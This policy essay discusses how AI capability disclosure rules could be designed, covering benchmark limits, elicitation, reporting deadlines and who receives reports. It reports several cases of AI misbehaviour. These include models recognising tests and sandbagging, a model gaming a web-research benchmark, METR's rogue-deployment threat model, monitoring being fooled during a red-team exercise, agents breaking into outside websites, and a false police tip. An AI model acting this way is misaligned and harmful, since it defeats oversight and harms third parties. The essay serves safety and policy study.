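A fixed benchmark score would leave less room for argument. The law would set a test and a pass mark, and anyone with access to the model and the test could check the result. METR notes that the frameworks of xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely heavily on such scores. But a test can stop being informative within a year or so.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

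If a law passed in July 2025 had required a report when a model scored 50% on the test, the threshold would have seemed ambitious, since it was ten times the record. Fourteen months later the record was almost double the threshold, and every later model of similar strength would have triggered another report. A 99% threshold would not have triggered a report at any point during that rise. Neither threshold could have detected the advance shown by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, because the test had almost no room left for a better score.

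The same thing happened in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. A law that named the original test would have had to rely on the perfect score.

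Contamination raises a benchmark score without a matching gain in ability, while a company that wanted to avoid a report would try to lower its score by testing with little effort. Benchmarks are therefore better used as evidence that a model can do a listed task than as the definition of that task.

### A jump on a general index

A general index lasts longer because its operator can add harder tests as the old ones fill up. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. A rule that required a report whenever a model advanced the record by six months of progress at once would therefore need a jump of

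14 × 0.5 = 7 points.

According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. That 5-point gain equals a little over four months of progress, so the rule would not have required a report. But Fable 5.2 came out only 67 days after Astra, and at the usual rate the record would have risen by about 2.6 points in that time. The rule would have missed that progress was about twice as fast as usual, because it depends on the size of the gain and not on how long it took.

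It would also be easy to game. A company whose next model was 8 points better could train and score a halfway version first, splitting the gain into two steps of 4 points. Counting from the last report rather than the last model would prevent this. A report would be due whenever the record had risen 7 points since the last report, or about twice a year at the recent pace. The 5 points from Fable 5.2 would count towards the next report.

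An index can pick up a broad advance that nobody thought to list, but it can miss a narrow one. A model that became far better only at designing pathogens might barely raise its score. The index's operator also chooses the tests, and the developer would have to run them itself on a secret model. A health ministry or a bank could not tell from a 7-point rise what to prepare for. An index would work best as a backup. After a large rise, the developer would have to explain which abilities had improved.

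### Should beneficial capabilities count?

Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public to learn about beneficial capabilities as well as dangerous ones, but the frameworks they relied on list only dangerous ones. The ability to find a cure for a disease or design a much better battery would not normally cross any of the thresholds in the table.

OpenAI probably would not track the ability to automate a profession either. It tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Replacing most of a country's accountants might cause enough economic damage to be severe. But it would take time, and governments could respond with retraining or benefits, so it would probably fail the last criterion. That criterion makes sense for deciding which models need exceptional safeguards,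 but not for deciding what to disclose, because early warning is most useful when people still have time to respond.

The companies have already written a threshold for their own profession, and it shows how to write one for others. Anthropic's definition of automated research depends on whether a model could replace a whole group of workers at a competitive cost, and the same test would work for translators or radiologists. The policy also lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A company can compare a model with its own engineers, but would need outside help to compare it with radiologists.

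There are good reasons to keep the list short. Rivals could learn where to look from a report that a model can design better batteries, which could weaken the incentive to do the research, as Ball feared. Too many reports would also make the important ones harder to notice. A sensible test is whether knowing about a capability would change what people outside the company do, such as what a medical school teaches or how a regulator watches a market. Companies usually advertise useful abilities once they have something to sell, so the duty to report would matter most when a developer kept a model with such abilities for its own use or sold it privately to a few customers.

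## How developers can look for new capabilities

A disclosure rule has to specify how hard developers must look for new capabilities. METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve existing safety frameworks covered when or how often the company would test, and seven covered how to bring out a model's full abilities.

### A testing routine

Developers first choose what to test for. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, companies ask specialists how a serious harm could happen and which step stops most people who might attempt it. If hands-on laboratory work is the obstacle, the company tests whether its model can help a beginner do that work. Developers could use the same approach to choose tests for beneficial abilities. Radiologists, for example, could say which tasks would change their profession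 if a machine took them over.

The developer then tests checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early checkpoint that has not been fine-tuned. Late checkpoints can still differ in ways that matter. Anthropic gave two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, a result that tests of the older checkpoint alone would have missed.

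At each checkpoint, testers give the model good tools, a large budget and many attempts. They run the company's earlier models under the same conditions to see whether any ability they find is new, and ask human experts to try the same tasks to see how much it matters. They record the checkpoint, the date, the tools, the budget, every attempt and any human help. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration unless it includes the methods used to elicit them.

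Finally, someone has to decide whether the results trigger disclosure. The Forum recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for acting on the results. A disclosure rule could require the company to name that person and have them record the reasons for each decision, including decisions not to report.

Written reasons matter because the same evidence can support more than one answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

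### Benchmarks, experts and trials

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest way to look for new capabilities. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. A developer can run such a test on every checkpoint and compare the scores with those of earlier models. But a benchmark covers only what its designers put into it, and good ones are becoming harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

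In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to do something dangerous or difficult, and change their approach as they learn what works. One success proves that the model has the ability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that one success does not show whether the model would reliably help non-experts. Several company thresholds depend on whether it would, so testing them properly requires a controlled trial in which only some participants have the model.

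Researchers often call the difference between the two groups "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that in AI safety the word usually refers to help that creates or increases a risk, while elsewhere it can mean any improvement in people's performance. The guidelines recommend stating the AI system tested, the outcome measured, the people studied and the comparison used. A capability report could include the same details.

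Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a large trial of this kind. Non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only ordinary internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third used the model only to revise plans they had written without it. Expert reviewers, who didn't know who had used the model, sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. Yet the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A developer that looked only at the quality of the model's answers might have reported a much broader ability to help attackers.

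Planning an attack is still much easier than carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks on tasks that model the steps needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use the best AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

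That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required roughly 250 people in each group. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate was also compatible with no effect.

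The result also became outdated quickly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with the models as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. Many of the failures therefore began with the wrong choice of materials or method rather than with poor manual skill. Models released in 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes found in earlier models' advice.

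Shorter trials can keep up better with new models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers each had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A developer could run such a trial for each important model, though it would show only how much the new model improves on the old one, not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

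### How many attempts are enough

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the probability that 50 attempts all fail, and the ability is missed, is 0.98^50, or 0.36. It takes about 150 attempts to reduce that probability to 0.05. A 2% success rate can matter a great deal when a failed attempt wastes little time or money and is easy to recognize, as it is for someone searching for a software flaw.

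The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failures | Chance of missing a 2% ability | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 26% |
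| 50 | 0.36 | 6% |
| 150 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.002 | 1% |

A report that a model "failed the test" means little without the number of attempts. Even then, the result applies only to one task under one set of conditions. A model that fails because it lacks a tool will also fail another hundred attempts without it, so testers should vary the prompts, tools and tasks as well as repeat the test.

Running many tests produces false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent tests on each checkpoint, and each has a 5% chance of flagging an improvement that is due to luck. The developer should expect an average of five false alarms per checkpoint, with a 99% chance of at least one. Repeating each flagged test on fresh tasks would cut this to an average of one every four checkpoints. But if each test catches a real ability 80% of the time, requiring two positive results would catch it only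 64% of the time. The repeat test should therefore use many more attempts than the first, which is practical because the developer has to repeat only a few tests.

### How much elicitation changes the result

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models' scores depend on the effort testers allow them. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than usual and repeated chances to submit an answer. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average to scores on FrontierMath. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose by a similar amount when the budget increased from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that people already run with large budgets, nearly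 doubling the budget added just 0.3 points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the model's score by about 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt has worked, so a test without feedback may understate what an attacker could do with the model.

Testing with too small a budget may be a growing problem. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly modest budgets, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget rose. A low fixed budget would therefore miss more of the newer models' ability and make progress look slower than it is. On the institute's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so even those scores were below what the models could reach.

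Tools and prompts can matter even more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* reports that METR found, on certain tasks for AI agents, much larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions. The user's skill matters too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with the novices, who were not using the models' full capabilities.

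No developer can prove that it has found the most a model can do, since a better prompt might always exist. A law could still require developers to test with at least the tools and budgets that their own engineers use for important work, and to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or spending reaches a stated limit. If the score were still rising at that limit, the developer would have to disclose this in its report.

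### Models that recognize tests

These calculations assume that a model tries equally hard in a test and in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to read 746 records of AI at work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. Given a random pair of one test record and one real record, the models rated the test record as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families that the paper compared.

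The experiment shows what models can recognize when someone asks, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. Its results also depend on the models answering honestly. What models write while working gives another clue, but they can recognize a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of records from one test of its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that awareness is falling.

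A model that recognises a test can score below or above its actual capability. Li and colleagues cite experiments showing that language models can deliberately underperform in tests, which is known as sandbagging, but these experiments do not establish how often frontier models do so of their own accord. A model can also score too high. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had got around BrowseComp, a test of web research, by using the same reasoning ability that the test was meant to measure.

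Developers need to read the test records behind a surprisingly high or low score before relying on it. They can also compare test results with the model's everyday work for the company's staff. If a model fails a programming test but regularly completes harder programming jobs for engineers, the test result is probably wrong. For disclosure, a score that is too low is a more serious problem than one that is too high, because it could hide an ability that the company would otherwise have to report.

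### Abilities nobody thought to test for

Threat modelling finds only dangers that somebody has imagined. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a mathematician's long collaboration with Claude, not from a routine pass-fail test. OpenAI learned how far it had underestimated one of its models after the model broke into Hugging Face.

The most direct way to look for new capabilities is open-ended exploration. Testers give a model a broad goal and good tools, without deciding in advance how it should proceed, and specialists check the results for anything surprising. Developers can easily do this half-heartedly because it is hard to score, so they might reserve a fixed share of their testing budget for it.

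Staff who use an unreleased model every day will often notice a new ability before the testers do. A company could give them a short form for reporting it, and require someone outside the model's development team to follow up. Some projects are secret even within the company, so the form would have to reach the small groups working on those too. Employees will mostly report abilities they see in their own work, so an AI company will get many reports about programming and few about fields such as farming.

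Usage logs depend less on what people choose to mention. Software can search them for types of task that the new model completes and its predecessors did not. Customers' conversations may be private or commercially sensitive, which limits who can read them, but logs of internal use raise fewer of these problems and exist before release. The Forum expects developers to learn more after release by watching how a much wider community uses the model.

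Outside inspectors face the same difficulty when they must choose their questions in advance. A METR researcher who had just run a study of four AI companies wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that having to tie every question to a specific risk left no room to discover "unknown unknowns". The researcher's friend compared this approach to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints.

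### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's study, published in May 2026, is the best example so far of testing that does not wait for a product launch. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models. METR examined what the models could do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

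METR measured capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used AI agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws or rebuilding an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

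METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

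METR also tested safeguards by having one of its researchers spend three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

The study had limits. The companies answered a fixed questionnaire, had their lawyers and communications staff review the answers before submitting them, and could remove information from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the evidence. According to the blog post, once more people could discuss it, they raised many considerations that the group had missed. Still, METR saw models and facts that a test of a released product would not have covered.

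METR argues that, at least for the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise from August to October 2026 and explains that METR accepts access and computing from companies but no payment. The depth of access still varies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal evidence, though Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from for a lighter review that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

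### Cost and a fixed schedule

Thorough testing is expensive. Running the UK institute's 71 hacking tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens for a single model. Even then, if a model can complete a task 20% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five attempts will fail. Trials with people also take a lot of time and recruiting. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each participant, which would have totaled almost 24,000 hours if everyone had attended all of them. Gupta and colleagues needed recruits whose scientific education fell within set limits, and separate panels of technical and operational experts to score the recruits' plans.

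No company could repeat all this for every checkpoint, and none needs to. The Forum describes starting with cheap comparisons against earlier models. If those cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the company tests for the particular skills whose absence holds attackers back, and if the model has those skills, the company simulates much of the attack with human participants. The comparisons will rarely rule out a dangerous ability in a company's best model, because that model will usually outperform all earlier ones. Most of the spending would therefore go to testing a few frontier models at the richest companies, which is reasonable.

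Unlike testing before each release, testing on a fixed schedule covers models that the company never intends to sell and stops the company from postponing awkward tests by postponing a launch. Its weakness is that new capabilities can appear between tests. If a company tests every three months, an ability that appears at a random time will go unnoticed for six weeks on average, and for up to three months, unless somebody finds it by chance.

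The best compromise is probably to run automated tests on every major checkpoint and a full assessment every three months, including open-ended exploration and a review of staff reports and logs. A large jump in scores, a new elicitation method or a plan to use a model widely inside the company should bring the next full assessment forward. Trials with human participants could run less often, with short ones like METR's pilot in between. Smaller developers whose models are clearly weaker than those already on public sale could skip the most expensive steps.

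## When a report is due and how much warning it gives

Regular testing limits how long a capability can go unnoticed, but a law must also specify when the time limit for reporting begins. Kokotajlo and Ball wrote that the public should learn of a capability when a developer "first observes" it, which could mean any of several dates.

### What "first observed" could mean

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 May. On 1 March, an engineer sees it break into a test server that every earlier model had failed to get into. On 13 March, a testing team gets the same result on fresh servers. On 10 April, the committee that applies the company's safety framework agrees that the model has reached a threshold.

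If the engineer's sighting counts, the duty to report begins on 1 March. This rule gives the most warning, but many of the reports would be wrong, because a surprising output can come from a leaked answer or a badly built test. The rule would also make a casual remark in a staff chat legally important. A nervous company might tell its engineers not to make such remarks, and lose one of its best ways to find abilities that nobody thought to test for.

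Requiring a report only after the test has been repeated avoids many mistakes and leaves a dated record. But the company decides when to repeat the test, and could put it off until after the launch.

The committee's decision comes closest to Ball's standard of being "really convinced". It is the most reliable basis for a report but also the easiest to delay, because the company chooses when the committee meets and how much evidence to require, and someone can always ask for one more test. In this example, waiting for the committee takes 40 of the 61 days before release.

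Evidence of a new ability may sit in a log for weeks before anyone reads it. A company cannot report what none of its staff know, but a rule that covered only what staff had read would give companies a reason to leave logs unread. The law could require regular log reviews and treat an alert from monitoring software as an observation made on the day of the alert.

### Two slow disclosures in 2026

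Two cases from 2026 show how long these steps can take when a company sets its own timetable. Both are incidents, not capability reports, because in each a model did something to another organization's website.

On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The prime minister called the delay "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister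 says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. With a deadline of 24 hours from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to send the email four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how soon OpenAI checked its logs. The company found the breach only because it was reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

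The email then sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours before anyone at Services Australia saw it. Information Age found that it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Anthropic's case was less serious. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

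Without a firm deadline, capability reports could easily be slower than breach reports. The victim of a breach may find out and complain, and investigators can usually confirm the breach by examining the computer involved. When a developer sees a new capability in its own laboratory, there is no victim to complain, and the developer can argue for weeks about whether the result is real.

### Deadlines in other fields

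A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. Because the deadline runs from the judgement rather than the discovery, a company could gain time by delaying its judgement, so the rule requires companies to make it "without unreasonable delay". For example, the SEC said a company would break the rule if its board committee deliberately met later than it normally could. A company that does not yet know the full impact must still file on time and add the details later. The attorney general can postpone publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

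Some companies began to file before they had decided whether an incident was material. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC's corporate disclosure division, encouraged them to put such filings under a different heading so that investors would not mistake them for reports of incidents confirmed to be material.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital components, requires reports in stages. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe security incident, within a month of the fuller notice.

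This still leaves open when a company becomes "aware". European data protection authorities have answered that question for a separate 72-hour deadline, which applies to breaches of personal data. Under their guidance, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, and it may investigate briefly first.

The European stages are the better model for AI capabilities. The SEC's rule suits a company that knows it has been attacked and has to work out how much the attack matters. A developer with a surprising test result may not know whether there is anything to report, and needs a way to pass on a suspicion. But the 24-hour limit, which makes sense for a flaw that criminals are already using, is probably too short for a new capability that may not reach them for months.

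### A provisional notice and a confirmed one

A law could require developers to log every credible sighting of a new capability and retest for it within seven days. If the capability appeared again, or the retest was unfinished, the developer would have to file a provisional notice within three more days. The notice would state the suspected capability, the date of the sighting and the tests still to be done. Within another 30 days, the developer would have to confirm the notice, withdraw it, or give reasons for a single extension. Other deadlines could also be reasonable, as long as a developer could not postpone a report by delaying its tests.

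In the example, the testing team would not have finished by 8 March, so the provisional notice would be due by 11 March. The committee's decision on 10 April would fall on the last day for confirming the notice.

OpenAI voluntarily did something close to this with Astra, giving a first notice on 7 August and a confirmation on 1 September. If it had waited until it was sure, the public would have had two days' notice of the release instead of 27.

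Reporting this quickly causes more false alarms, which the retest reduces but cannot eliminate. Officials who receive too many will stop taking them seriously, and a mistaken public notice could move share prices or push a rival to hurry. A company should face no penalty for withdrawing a notice it sent in good faith, since fear of punishment would make it wait for certainty before reporting. The office receiving the notices could also track how many each company withdraws, so that officials know how much weight to give its next one.

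False alarms do less damage when few people hear them, which is a reason to send provisional notices privately and publish the confirmed ones. O'Brien and colleagues designed their reporting system to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes publicly known. METR makes a comparison with zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. A researcher who finds one can disclose it responsibly without announcing it the same day.

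### Calculating the warning time

For a model that the developer releases, the warning time has two parts:

warning time = time from report to release + time from release until others match it

The second part depends on who the "others" are. Customers get the capability on release day, so a report on that day gives no warning of what they might do with it. But the developer can monitor customers, block misuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, therefore treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

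*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If a developer sees a hacking ability two months before release, and open-weight models match it six to seven months after release, a prompt report gives eight to nine months of warning, while a report on release day gives six to seven.

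The gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, meaning that a closed model on public sale had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The 64-day figure is the right one for warning time, because people could download the model from then on.

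The table applies both gaps to the model due for release on 1 May.

| Date of report | Warning if open-weight models take 6–7 months | Warning if they take 64 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, the engineer's sighting | 245–275 days | 125 days |
| 11 March, the latest date for a provisional notice | 235–265 days | 115 days |
| 10 April, the committee's decision | 205–235 days | 85 days |
| 1 May, the release | 184–214 days | 64 days |

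Retesting for ten days reduces the possible warning by about 4% with the longer gap and 8% with the shorter one, which seems acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms. Waiting for the committee reduces it by around 15% with the longer gap and almost a third with the shorter one, so prompt reporting matters most where open-weight models catch up fastest.

This calculation does not work for a model the developer never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because there is no release date to count from. Outsiders might first learn of an ability when another company sells a model that has it. Published gaps also leave out the time a developer spends with a model before selling it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If developers reported an ability when they first observed it, outsiders could use that time too.

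### How firm the gap is

No single figure for the gap suits every capability. In the UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro performed similarly on simulated network attacks to a closed model released in June, a gap of about five months. The same model was 64 days behind on Raschka's general index.

The gap also varies by task within a field. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack, though it considered the second figure weaker evidence. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

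The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Public tests may make open-weight models look closer than they are, because developers can train models to do well on tests they have seen. Anyone planning defences should still assume a gap near the short end of these estimates, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

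### What uses up the time

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organizations, including defenders who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the head start they describe is close to the gaps others have measured. However, the defenders had the model itself to help them find flaws, while a notice alone would only have told them to prepare.

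Defenders need enough warning to find a flaw, write a fix and get it onto people's computers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

Thieves could end the warning time at once by stealing the model, or a rival may already have the same ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, introduced in August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that this beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If an American developer had first seen that score in an unreleased model the same week, its report would have given almost no warning, instead of the half year the usual gap suggested. The developer could not have known this beforehand, but an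 office that received reports from several developers would have a better chance of noticing.

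## Who receives the report

An office that receives reports from several developers can notice a capability spreading, but only if someone there reads them and knows how to respond. Kokotajlo and Ball suggested using the body that is now CAISI as a channel to the public. Other recipients could also make good use of a report, though any of them could misuse it.

### The possible recipients

According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a government recipient must be able to keep the information secure, understand it, respond with real resources and legal authority, and act impartially. The table applies similar criteria to every potential recipient.

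| Recipient | What it could do | How it could misuse the report | Could it judge the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical agency, such as CAISI | Repeat the test and check other companies' models | Favour companies it works with closely | Yes, with help on biology and weapons |
| Intelligence and security agencies | Protect government networks and look for the same capability abroad | Use the capability for their own hacking or surveillance | Yes for hacking, less so for medicine or jobs |
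| State office | Warn local hospitals, utilities and emergency services | Put political pressure on a company | Rarely without outside help |
| Legislators | Hold hearings, pay for defences and change the law | Leak it or help a favoured company | Rarely without outside help |
| Defenders, such as software makers and grid operators | Fix flaws and strengthen their systems | Gain an advantage over competitors | Yes for their own field, less so for AI |
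| Other developers | Test their own models and add safeguards | Copy the advance | Yes |
| Allied governments | Prepare their own defences | Pass it to their own companies or spies | A few could |
| The public | Adapt, and press for new laws | Criminals and hostile governments would read it too | Outside experts could, given enough detail |

A technical agency is the natural first recipient because it can check the developer's claim. Security agencies know more about foreign threats, but they have a conflict of interest. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a model that finds unknown flaws.

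The people who most need a warning often work outside the federal government. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could use a warning to improve their screening for dangerous sequences. They would not need to assess the AI test themselves if an agency they trusted had already done so. A state could pass warnings to its hospitals and water suppliers, and California already requires developers to report serious AI incidents to its emergency services office.

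Allied governments face many of the same attacks, but it may be unclear whom to tell in each one. The UK has an institute that can test models. Germany is planning one, but its scope is unsettled, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

### A central office that passes reports on

O’Brien and colleagues based their reporting system on the way security researchers disclose software flaws, and revised it during interviews with 66 experts. It works in four steps:

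1. A "finder" discovers a dual-use capability. This is usually the developer, but could be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a "coordinator", preferably a government office with secure and legally protected channels.
3. The coordinator works out what kind of danger the capability poses and how serious it is, then sends the report to the agency that leads on that danger.
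4. That agency checks the finding and brings in "defenders", the agencies, companies and other organizations that can reduce the harm.

In the paper's main example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in the systems of several industries so that the systems' owners can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it. The example is invented and everything in it goes well, but it shows why agencies that receive a report may also need access to the model.

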